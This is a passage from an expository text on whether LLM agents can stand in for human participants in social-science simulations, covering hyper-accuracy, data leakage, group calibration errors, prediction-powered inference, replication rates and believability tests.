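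Widening the spread of simulated answers doesn't necessarily improve a simulation. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) warns that the extra variation can be bias or noise from the model instead of real differences between people. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues examined, further training on people's earlier answers raised the spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure, but the model became worse at predicting individual people's answers to particular questions.

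Models also know more than people do, which narrows the spread in another way. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median guess was only 9 pounds out, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" with ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With the newest models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right and the middle half of the simulated participants all gave it. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". The median of a human crowd can also be close to the truth, so a researcher who compared only the medians might have missed the problem. The human median is accurate because individual errors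 cancel out, whereas the simulated participants made hardly any errors.

Newer models show the same distortion. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on this test, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. Giving a model only four short notes to answer from brought its scores much closer to human ones, though it didn't always forget the same things as people. This matters for any simulation of learning or persuasion. In an experiment with reading materials, the unmodified models predicted that students would answer every question correctly.

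Simulated behaviour can also be too uniform. τ-bench tests AI assistants on customer-service requests, usually from customers played by a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models. The simulated customers gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly adjusted to the assistant's mistakes instead of complaining. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Apart from OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

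### Totals that hide groups

A simulation can have a Wasserstein distance of zero from the real answers and still be wrong about who gave which answer. Suppose that all the members who rated the advertising ban 1 were newcomers and all those who rated it 5 were long-standing members. If the agents playing newcomers answer 5 and those playing long-standing members answer 1, the overall distribution of answers can still match exactly, even though each of these agents is wrong.

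Real cases are less extreme, but simulated people seem to represent some groups better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, to play customers in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the assistant throughout and also played the simulated customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the assistant succeeded with simulated customers. Their calibration error is the average, across the six levels, of the absolute gap between the assistant's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people. It would be zero if the simulated customers perfectly predicted the assistant's success with people.

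Among Americans, the calibration error was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also completed fewer tasks for the Black speakers (39.4 per cent) than for the white speakers (50.6 per cent). Outside the United States, the researchers could recruit only people aged 18 to 34, so the table is limited to that age group.

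| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error (percentage points) | Tasks the assistant completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |

Part of each calibration error is an artefact. The error ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and chance alone would produce an error of several points in groups this small. Sorting the tasks by difficulty adds to the error. The hardest level contains tasks that the assistant failed in all five attempts with simulated customers, and the assistant would probably have succeeded at some of them on a sixth attempt, even with another simulated customer. We therefore shouldn't read much into the differences between countries, whose success rates did not differ by a statistically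 significant amount. The difference between the two American groups is harder to dismiss. The sorting affected both groups in the same way, and the difference in the assistant's success remained highly significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated customers, whose instructions contained no information about identity, so the study does not show that an agent with a suitable persona would fail. The researchers also found that telling the simulated customers to be less polite could reduce the error for the groups they had represented worst, so some of the problem may be fixable.

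The usual summary figures would not have revealed these failures, because conversations with simulated and real customers had similar numbers of turns, actions and words per turn. But simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2 per cent of their turns, compared with 19.9 per cent for people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and held the assistant responsible for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5 per cent of those with people, who more often misunderstood or only partly followed their instructions. A company relying on the simulation would therefore have tried to fix the wrong problems.

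Comparing agents and people group by group addresses this problem, but it requires enough human data for every group, because the precision floor that Shao and colleagues describe applies to each group separately. If only 60 of the forum's survey respondents were newcomers, the operator cannot show that the agents playing newcomers are accurate to within a few percentage points, even if the simulation closely matches the forum as a whole.

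### The right outcome by the wrong route

In the runs with the moderation rule, abuse on the simulated forum fell by a fifth. Abusive members might have learned to control themselves, or the people they used to insult might have stopped posting, leaving fewer targets. If abuse on the real forum later fell by a fifth as well, the operator could not tell from the match which of these had happened in either forum. The operator would want to keep the rule in the first case and abolish it in the second. Schelling's warning about inferring motives from group patterns applies here too.

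Lee and Seering (2026), in *SLALOM*, call this the "stopped clock" problem, since a stopped clock also shows the right time now and then. Their solution is pattern-oriented modelling, a method from ecology that requires a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once, at different scales. A model of a fish school, for example, might have to match the distance between neighbouring fish, the shape of the school and the way it turns. A model with the wrong mechanism may match one of these by luck, but it is less likely to match them all.

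Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, show why matching a single pattern is not enough to validate a simulation. They simulated about 12,000 people leaving a football stadium after a university graduation ceremony, and compared the result with video of the event in two successive years. They measured how many people were in one area over time, where they stood, and which way they walked. They compared positions using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average distance in metres that the simulated crowd would have to move to match the real one. When they added a language model to a conventional crowd model, the agents' directions became more realistic but their timing and positions became less realistic. A researcher who had checked only directions would have reported an improvement. A redesigned version improved the timing, recovered the accuracy of the positions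 and kept most of the gain in direction.

SLALOM applies the same idea to the course of a conversation. It turns the text of a simulation into several series of numbers over time and checks whether they pass through a sequence of "gates", like a skier on a slalom course. Lee and Seering built their gates from the AMI Meeting Corpus, a collection of recorded meetings in which 15 groups of four people each designed a product over four meetings. They joined each group's meetings into one timeline, divided it into 100 equal steps, and measured three things at each step:

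- hierarchy, or how unequally the members share the talking, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone says the same number of words
- divergence, or how far apart the contributions are in meaning, according to an embedding model
- cohesion, or how closely the members match one another's style of language

A gate is the range within two standard deviations of the human average at a given point, and Lee and Seering discard any simulation that misses one. A quarter of the way through, the average Gini coefficient for humans was about 0.48, because a few people did much of the talking. By 70 per cent of the way through, it had fallen to 0.32 and cohesion had risen to about 0.5. Lee and Seering link these points to the theory that teams go through phases of forming, storming, norming and performing.

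They then use dynamic time warping to score how closely the whole course of a simulation follows the human one. This method stretches or compresses time to find the best match between two series, while keeping events in the same order. Suppose the real forum has 2, 2, 8 and 3 abusive posts in four successive weeks, and the simulated forum has 2, 8, 3 and 3. A week-by-week comparison finds gaps of 0, 6, 5 and 0, a total of 11. Dynamic time warping matches the simulated 2 with both real 2s, the 8 with the 8, and both simulated 3s with the real 3, so the total gap is 0. This flexibility is useful when a simulated discussion takes 50 turns to settle something that people settle in 100, but it is a drawback if the forum's operator needs to know when abuse will rise.

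To demonstrate the method, Lee and Seering scored three hypothetical trajectories, none of which came from a simulation with LLM agents. The trajectory that went through all the expected phases had a cost of 0.049. One in which the group's hierarchy and divergence stayed almost flat had a cost of 0.096, and one in which a single speaker came to dominate and cohesion collapsed had a cost of 0.480. These costs show that the score ranks clear failures in a sensible order, but not yet that it can catch a real simulation with the wrong mechanism. Lee and Seering also don't say what cost would be too high.

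SLALOM also needs reference data with many measurements over the whole period. Lee and Seering acknowledge that such data are often scarce in social science and that the gates become arbitrary without them. Even with good data, several wrong mechanisms might pass through the same gates. Testing against more patterns reduces the number of possible mechanisms, but cannot guarantee that the one left is right.

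Some researchers therefore also ask for an explicit hypothesis about the mechanism. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) sorts simulations into levels by how much their builders claim about the mechanism, and illustrates each level with a simulation of polarisation on a social media site.

| Level | What the builders add | Polarisation example |
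|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply freely, with no stated aim |
| 1 | A defined pattern to reproduce | Agents' opinions form opposing clusters, as measured by sentiment scores |
| 2 | A hypothesis linking parts of the simulation to real causes | Agents engage with posts they agree with, and the site's feed then promotes those posts |
| 3 | Evidence that bears on the hypothesis | Agents' opinions start from survey data, and polarisation falls when the builders weaken the feed's effect |

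The level above these, Ω, is a simulation known to contain every real mechanism, which Zhao, Pham and Vincent say nobody can reach. They do not regard lower levels as worse. A level 1 simulation may be enough to forecast polarisation on similar sites, if researchers can check its forecasts against what happens. It does not support claims about an untried intervention, because such claims assume that particular parts of the simulation cause the outcome. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can produce the right products, but most people do not multiply that way, so the sticks cannot predict how tiredness affects mental arithmetic. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* similarly warns that agents may behave plausibly in familiar conditions and fail when researchers change them.

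For the forum, the researcher could propose that the rule works because members fear suspension, and then run the simulation with the warnings but without the threat. If abuse falls just as much, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for the agents. An experiment inside the simulation shows what drives the agents, but only evidence from people can show that the same thing drives members. The scale's inventors leave it to each field to decide how much of that evidence is enough.

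### Findings the model has already read

Aher and colleagues also simulated Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger, in fact an actor, increasingly strong electric shocks. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 (65 per cent) continued to the end, as did 75 of the 100 simulated participants. Chance could easily produce this difference in samples of this size, so it would not be statistically significant. But the experiment is among the most famous in psychology, and Aher and colleagues think that descriptions of it were almost certainly in the models' training data. The model may have captured something about how people respond to authority, or it may have reproduced the published result. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario of the same kind, as well as new questions for their wisdom-of-crowds test.

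This problem, known as data leakage, has led to a dispute over a study of how groups form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play the naming game, which is also used in experiments with people. At each step, two randomly picked agents each choose a name from the same ten letters. They gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games and is not told that it belongs to a group. With all but the oldest of four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups also favoured certain letters even when the agents, tested alone, had no preference, and a small number of agents who always used another letter could get everyone else to switch to it.

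In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the agents might only be acting out research they had read. They gave the rules of the game to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether it resembled anything in social science, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that players should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that a single convention would win. Agents that develop conventions as people do and agents that follow the published literature would produce the same record of play, so no statistical comparison of that record with human data can tell them apart. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's program discards an agent's other options after a successful match, which makes agreement more likely from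 the start.

Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the game would not help much, since a model can recognise its structure under other names. A wholly new game would help, but researchers would need to invent one worth studying and find out how people play it. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the problem is intractable unless researchers control what goes into the training data. They add that a kind of leakage can affect people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games.

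In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that discarding the other options is a standard part of the naming game. It helps two agents agree, but different pairs first agree on different letters, and what needs explaining is how the whole group then settles on one. When they asked the models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. If the agents had followed the strategy the models described and stuck to the first letter that worked, the group would not have reached agreement. A fixed script also cannot easily explain why stubborn minorities could get a group to abandon an established letter, or why groups of agents running on one model sometimes did so without any minority.

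These last two results are the reply's best evidence, because they depend on what agents did and not on what models said about the game. Otherwise, both sides rely on questioning the models, which shows that a model knows something but not that it uses this knowledge when it plays. The reply still does not show that the agents behave like people. When Flint Ashery and colleagues examined a version with two letters, agents that had succeeded in their first game repeated their choice 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that had failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A simple habit of adapting to recent partners may explain much of the group's behaviour without human psychology or remembered research.

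If agents owe their habits to the literature, that is a serious fault in a simulation offered as evidence about people. It is not a serious fault in the work of Flint Ashery and colleagues, because they were studying populations of AI agents and expressly did not treat them as stand-ins for human participants. They acknowledge the problem for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or refuse. In informal tests in 2024, most models reported that they had based their choices on existing research.

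Leakage is more likely in some settings than in others. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which uses language models to predict how users will respond to product changes, checked its predictions and found little sign of memorisation. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 research papers. The model reported remembering 14, but when asked for their main effect sizes, it did not come within 0.20 standard deviations of the correct figure for any of them. These results are only partly reassuring, because a model that cannot recall the size of an effect may still recall its direction, which is often enough to make a simulation look successful.

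The safest test uses human data that the model cannot have been trained on. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it was released a month before τ-bench. Removing names and dates from a prompt is a weaker precaution, since Wu and colleagues note that a model can often still identify the event. Tests on new material are still rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared a model's predictions with human ones on new scenarios. For such a test, the forum's operator can use an unpublished survey of its members. But if the forum's threads are public, the model may have been trained on everything those members posted about the ban.

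## What statistics can still establish about simulated behaviour

A researcher can use an unpublished survey of the forum's members to correct the agents' answers as well as to test them. The researcher measures how far the agents' answers are from the members' on average, corrects the agents' figure by that amount, and attaches a margin of error to the result, as a pollster would. This works even if the agents are poor imitations of people. It is the best reply that supporters of measurement have to the evidence that agents are too uniform, or wrong about particular groups.

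Hullman, Broska and colleagues call this approach statistical calibration in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They contrast it with heuristic validation, such as the common "validate-then-simulate" approach, in which researchers assume without correction that a match in one setting will hold in another.

### Why a match in one setting guarantees nothing in the next

Researchers use heuristic validation to support both modest and sweeping claims. Some check a simulated game against human data and then change only the number of rounds. The developers of Centaur, a language model trained further on the results of psychology experiments, claimed that it could simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested that kind of claim by slightly rewording questions in ways that greatly changed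 their meaning. People's answers then differed notably from the models' answers, including Centaur's. The paper recommends checking a model against human responses for every new application, which would remove most of the saving from simulating participants.

Hullman and colleagues draw on work in econometrics to give two conditions that must both hold for agents to safely replace people. One is that there is no data leakage, which researchers can ensure by using models with documented training data or scenarios newer than the model.

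The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying, and this is much harder to meet. Suppose that newcomers and long-standing members support a rule equally, but the agents overstate newcomers' support by 5 points and understate that of long-standing members by 5. The researcher will then report a 10-point gap that does not exist. Even a highly accurate model can produce biased estimates. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, yet the estimates that used its labels had a bias of roughly 30 per cent, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

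To check the second condition, the researcher would have to know how people answer in the new setting. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who knew that would no longer need the simulation.

Researchers can safely make a narrower generalisation, from a random sample of scenarios to a full list drawn up in advance. If the operator has 200 possible wordings for the warning, the researcher can pick 40 at random and compare the agents' predictions with members' reactions to them. The average error on those 40 is then a fair estimate of the average error on all 200, even if the model has memorised some of the wordings, provided that nobody used the 40 to improve the prompts. This guarantee does not extend to warnings outside the list, for which the error could be quite different.

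### Correcting the agents with a small human sample

Calibration needs a large set of LLM answers and a smaller paired set, in which both a person and the model have answered. The simplest version of the estimate is

estimate = mean LLM answer over the large set + mean of (human answer − LLM answer) over the paired set

Suppose the forum has 10,000 members, each with an agent. The researcher asks every agent whether it would accept the new rule, and 62 per cent say yes. The researcher also asks 200 randomly chosen members, and 50 per cent say yes, compared with 60 per cent of their agents. The agents are therefore 10 points too favourable, and the estimate is 0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52.

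The result differs from the members' own 50 per cent because the 200 agents in the paired set were a little less favourable than agents in general (60 per cent against 62). This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many sceptical members, and the calculation allows for that.

How much the agents add depends on how often they disagree with the members they represent. Each pair contributes a difference of 0 if the two answers agree, and of 1 or −1 if they don't. The variance of these differences is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference. With 10 per cent disagreement it is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and the standard error of the estimate is

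√(0.09 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000) ≈ 0.022

The 200 members alone would give a standard error of √(0.25 / 200), or about 0.035. To reach 0.022 without agents, the researcher would have to question about 530 members. With 30 per cent disagreement, however, using the agents gives a standard error of about 0.038, which is worse than using the 200 members alone. The break-even disagreement rate in this example is just over 25 per cent.

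The second term under the square root is tiny, so even an unlimited number of agents would only reduce the standard error from 0.022 to 0.021. Unlike in an ordinary significance test, the number of agents therefore cannot determine the verdict.

A refinement called prediction-powered inference gives the agents a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = human mean − λ × (LLM mean over the paired set − LLM mean over the large set)

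With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human data. With 30 per cent disagreement, a weight of λ = 0.4 gives a standard error of about 0.032, so adding the agents improves precision about as much as adding roughly 40 members would. If the researcher tunes the weight well and the samples are large, adding the agents should not make the estimate less precise than one based on the human data alone.

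The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model, but it does assume that the 200 members are a random sample of the forum, or that the researcher can reweight them to resemble one, and that nobody trained the model on their answers. If the 200 were volunteers who resented the moderators, calibration would shift the estimate towards their views. The guarantee also applies to the method over many samples, so any single calibrated estimate can still be far from the true value.

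The gains in precision so far are small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 LLM answers to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human answers, a gain of about 13 per cent. Another study, with 100 human respondents in each of two large surveys, gained at most 14 per cent. It is therefore optimistic to assume that an agent disagrees with its member only one time in ten. Hullman and colleagues think better models would help only up to a point, because people often give different answers to the same question on different occasions and no model can predict that.

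Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found even less benefit. They had GPT-4o agents repeat three experiments on foreign-policy judgement, one of which tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. When they calibrated the agents with a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.085. The error was 0.086 when they used the same human data without any agents, and 0.100 when they calibrated with the agents at full weight. The best weight was typically about 0.11, so the agents' answers contributed little to the calibrated estimates.

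They also tried human samples that over-represented some kinds of people, where one might expect agents to be most useful. Calibration reduced the error in 40.7 per cent of 120,000 trials, but the average error was higher with the agents than without. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several versions of the method improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between human and model answers. Present evidence favours spending much of that budget on human answers.

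### Predicting the results of experiments

Calibration uses agents to sharpen an estimate already based on human data. A more ambitious use is to predict the results of an experiment on people before anyone runs it. The best evidence that models can do this comes from the archive of 70 survey experiments that Shao and colleagues reanalysed. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assembled it for *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, using preregistered studies with 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They correlated as strongly, or nearly as strongly, with results that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memory cannot explain the success. In a second archive, of 15 very large studies that each tested many treatments, the correlations were lower but comparable to those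 of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A consistent exaggeration is fairly easy to correct, though, and Shao and colleagues scaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies. GPT-4's squared error was 10 per cent lower than that of a no-effect prediction before the correction and 66 per cent lower after it. In 16 comparisons before the correction and 22 after it, GPT-4 passed an equivalence test that the no-effect prediction failed. This is a stronger form of heuristic validation, because the correction is estimated from some studies and improves predictions for others. The correction relies on the next experiment being similar to those in the archive.

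Developers can also train a model to predict how people will respond. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained an open model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies that were not in its training data, its answers matched the distributions of human answers 26 per cent better than those of the same model without the extra training.

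In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) report a larger replication with less favourable results. They drew experiments at random from five leading journals in psychology and management and replaced the participants with GPT-4. The final version, published in *Nature Computational Science*, covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects replicated, meaning that the simulated effect was significant and had the same direction as in the original study. But 68 to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant among people were significant among the simulated participants.

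In the original version, GPT-4 replicated 76 per cent of the effects that were significant among people, but it also produced a significant effect in 72 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. A significant result in the simulation is therefore weak evidence of an effect in people. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible experiments would work on people. About 15 of those 20 would produce a significant result in the simulation, but so would about 58 of the other 80. A researcher who took every significant result forward would keep about 73 experiments, and only about a fifth of them would work, roughly the same share as among the original 100.

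This calculation is a little harsh, because a non-significant result in people does not rule out an effect. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect an effect that GPT-4 reproduced. Even so, only 19 per cent of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size.

In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li suggests that agents' answers vary less within each group because repeated calls to a model are essentially calls to the same respondent, whereas people are distracted by other thoughts. Researchers usually measure an effect in standard deviations, so less variation makes the same difference in averages count as a larger effect. If a message raises the average rating by 0.3 points among both people and agents, and the standard deviation is 1.2 for people and 0.6 for agents, the effect is 0.25 standard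 deviations for people and 0.5 for agents. The significance tests are therefore overconfident partly because agents are too much alike.

The results of Ashokkumar and colleagues and of Cui and colleagues are compatible if we distinguish ranking effects from detecting them. A model that exaggerates every effect can still rank large effects above small ones, which helps in deciding which of several warnings to try on members first. But the model's p-value is close to worthless for determining whether a particular warning has any effect at all. The replication rate for main effects also fell from 77 to 42 per cent in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, which is discouraging for a forum whose worst quarrels are presumably about such topics.

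### Testing one hypothesis at a time

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, want comparisons of this kind to replace human judges. They raise three objections to Turing-style tests:

- The verdict is subjective, and it depends on how fluent the judge expects a human or a machine to be.
- It is a yes or a no, which does not reveal what is missing from the imitation.
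- It is expensive, because every new agent needs new judges.

Liu and colleagues add that as models improve, passing the test increasingly depends on imitating a human style. Their alternative, HumanStudy-Bench, contains 12 published studies that a computer can administer to agents, including classic work on how framing affects choices, on bargaining games and on how people form impressions of others. They score agents on 45 hypotheses from these studies, all supported by later research on people. They tested ten models, many of them small and inexpensive, with four designs: no instructions about whom to play, instructions to act as a human participant, added demographic details, and a full life story.

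One of their two scores, the Probability Alignment Score (PAS), measures whether agents and people lead to the same conclusion about an effect. In its simplest form it is

PAS = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

where π_h is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π_a is the same probability given the agents' data. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. If the agents' data make the effect unlikely, with a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.14. When direction matters, the calculation has three possibilities (a positive effect, a negative one or none), so strong effects in opposite directions get a score near zero. The other score, the Effect Consistency Score (ECS), compares the sizes of the effects. It is 1 if the agents' effects are the same size as the human ones, and 0 if they are no closer than two unrelated sets of numbers would be.

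Across the 40 combinations of model and design, the PAS ranged from 0.359 to 0.589 and the ECS from −0.008 to 0.292. Even the best combination matched the conclusion from the human data on only about 59 per cent of the tests. Where the human study had found an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Where the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. The low scores are more striking because several of these studies are among the best known in psychology, so leakage should have helped the models.

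The PAS slightly exaggerates the failure, because when the human evidence is uncertain, even agents that reproduce it perfectly cannot score 1. If the human data give an effect a probability of 0.8, agents whose data give the same probability score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Scores around 0.5 are still poor, because most of the original findings were strong.

The detailed results are also evidence against heuristic validation. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to act as a human participant, scored 0.62 on the social psychology studies and 0.26 on the strategic games, so a researcher who had checked only the studies would have trusted it too much on the games. Adding the instruction to a model that had none improved the score on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 15 others. Demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and life stories barely changed it.

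HumanStudy-Bench avoids the three problems that Liu and colleagues attribute to judges, because it applies the same rules to every agent, shows which effects are missing, and makes new agents cheap to test. People still had to use their judgement to choose the studies and turn laboratory tasks into text, but only once. However, a judge who reads a transcript can object to anything in it, including a fault that nobody thought to look for. The benchmark detects only failures that bear on its 45 hypotheses, so an agent could reproduce all 45 and still write nothing like a forum member.

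### From separate answers to interacting agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people and models answering alone. Cui and colleagues left out experiments that required team cooperation or group interaction, because they thought a language model could not replicate them. For simulations where agents do interact, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes a useful distinction between collective outcomes that arise from structured decisions, as in a game, and those that emerge in a less structured social setting. Games are easier to analyse statistically because they record choices and not just talk.

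Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, propose a two-stage procedure. Researchers first add components to an agent until it reproduces known human results, then use it to predict behaviour in conditions that nobody has tried. Their first test was a game in which a player sees someone refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to have $6 taken away from that person. In the human experiment, players who punished selfishness won more trust from others and were more trustworthy, later returning more of the money that others sent them.

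The simplest agents, running on GPT-4o, punished every time. Giving each agent a different persona produced some variety, but other agents still trusted punishers no more than non-punishers until Cross and colleagues prompted them to think about their partner's intentions. The agents then sent punishers 22 per cent more.

In the second test, groups of four decided how much to pay into a common fund, which the game doubled and shared equally. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each player did better by contributing less. In some rounds players could send notes about one another to future partners (gossip), and in some they could also vote to exclude a player. Cross and colleagues looked for six patterns from the human study.

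| Pattern among people | Agents with personas and reflection on partners | The same agents, also told to think strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip with exclusion raises contributions above the basic game | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip alone raises contributions above the basic game | Yes | Yes |
| Gossip with exclusion raises them more than gossip alone | No | Yes |
| Contributions rise over time with gossip and exclusion | Yes | Yes |
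| Contributions fall over time with gossip alone | No, they rose | No, they stayed flat |
| Contributions fall over time in the basic game | No | Yes |

Under pattern-oriented modelling, a match on five of six patterns is good evidence, but two problems weaken it here. Cross and colleagues kept the strategic component because it improved the match, so the same six patterns cannot independently test it, although the improved agents still reproduced the punishment results. The statistical tests also treat the 120 agents as independent observations, but the agents came from five runs of 24 players who met and gossiped about one another. If each run counts as one observation, a two-sided exact test comparing two conditions could not give a p-value below 0.06, even if all five runs agreed.

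The second stage produced predictions. Agents punished selfishness 64.8 per cent of the time when others would know about it and 48.9 per cent when nobody would, and a discussion before each round raised contributions by about 7 per cent. Cross and colleagues take the first result to show how much punishment is due to concern for reputation, but so far it shows this only for GPT-4o agents. They say the next step is to test the predictions on people, and until someone does, the two-stage procedure is a careful form of heuristic validation.

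Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) show in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* that LLM agents can match group patterns without matching individual behaviour. They used agents to repeat a large human experiment in which hundreds of players, each linked to a few neighbours, repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with them or exploit them. Of nine open models, they kept the one whose overall level of cooperation was closest to the human level. It reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling-off. But on a grid of 625 players, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents (standard deviation 0.069) than among the people (0.170), and the agents responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the fluctuations in the grid simulation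 more like those in the human experiment, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's.

Calibration can extend to interacting agents if the unit of analysis is the group instead of the person. Zhu and colleagues did this with 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which advisers advised a leader. They paired each human group with a simulated group that received the same treatment. Each group produced one decision, either its members' median answer or the leader's choice. In five of six comparisons, the treatment effect had the same direction in human and simulated groups. Calibration moved the simulated effects closer to the human ones, though with wider margins of error than for individuals. They compared calibration with using human data alone for individuals but not for groups, so it remains unclear whether simulated groups add anything to a sample of real groups.

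Pairing whole groups solves the problem of independence, but it requires data on many groups. In the forum example, the 200 paired cases were 200 members. If the outcome depends on everyone's interactions, the same number of cases would require 200 forums, and the operator has one. Human data on groups are also less precise because there are fewer groups than people. In a group discussion experiment that Shao and colleagues examined, the human effect was 2.9 facts and the precision floor was 1.33 facts, nearly half of the effect. The operator cannot avoid the problem by calibrating each agent separately because, as Li and Tao point out, collective outcomes also depend on who sees which posts, in what order agents act and what the rules allow.

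All of these methods, whether the cases are people or groups, need a defined quantity and human data on it. The operator could trial the warnings on a random sample of members, record how many of them post abuse again within a week, and use the result to calibrate the agents' figure. In a 2025 post on a statistics blog, Hullman distinguishes filling gaps in human data, which models may do well, from extrapolating to new scenarios, where researchers have only heuristics. The full rule, with its week-long suspensions, is a new scenario until the operator imposes it. The operator also has questions for which no one has defined a quantity that the agents could get right or wrong, such as whether a real member might have written a warned agent's sulky reply.

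## Believability: asking people whether agents behave credibly

Even without reference data, someone who reads the warned agent's sulky reply can judge whether a forum member might have written it. This is a judgement of believability, the degree to which people find an agent's behaviour credible for the character and the situation. The idea comes from the design of interactive characters. *Perceived AGI* (2026) explains that designers used the word for whatever makes an artificial character seem alive, and looked for it in emotion and personality more than in problem-solving ability. In a game, for example, a shopkeeper has to seem like a shopkeeper, but players don't mind whether a real one would have acted the same way.

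Believability is not enough to validate a simulation of real people, because a credible act may not be a likely one. Suppose that of every 100 members who receive a warning on the real forum, 60 say nothing, 25 apologise and 15 argue. In the simulation, all 100 argue. A reader who sees the simulated replies one at a time will probably find each one credible, since people do argue with moderators, but 85 of the 100 agents would have to act differently to match the members. Real behaviour can also be hard to believe. A member who has been courteous for ten years may post a string of insults one night, and a reader would probably mark the same behaviour in an agent as a fault. Believability ratings therefore tend to favour typical behaviour, and agents' behaviour is often too typical already.

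### The Smallville study

The usual way of measuring believability in LLM agents comes from *Generative Agents*, whose town, Smallville, had 25 inhabitants. Each agent started with a paragraph describing its job and relationships, and the simulation ran for two simulated days. Park and colleagues then interviewed the agents, which is possible because an agent that runs on a language model can answer questions in ordinary English. They wrote five questions for each of five areas:

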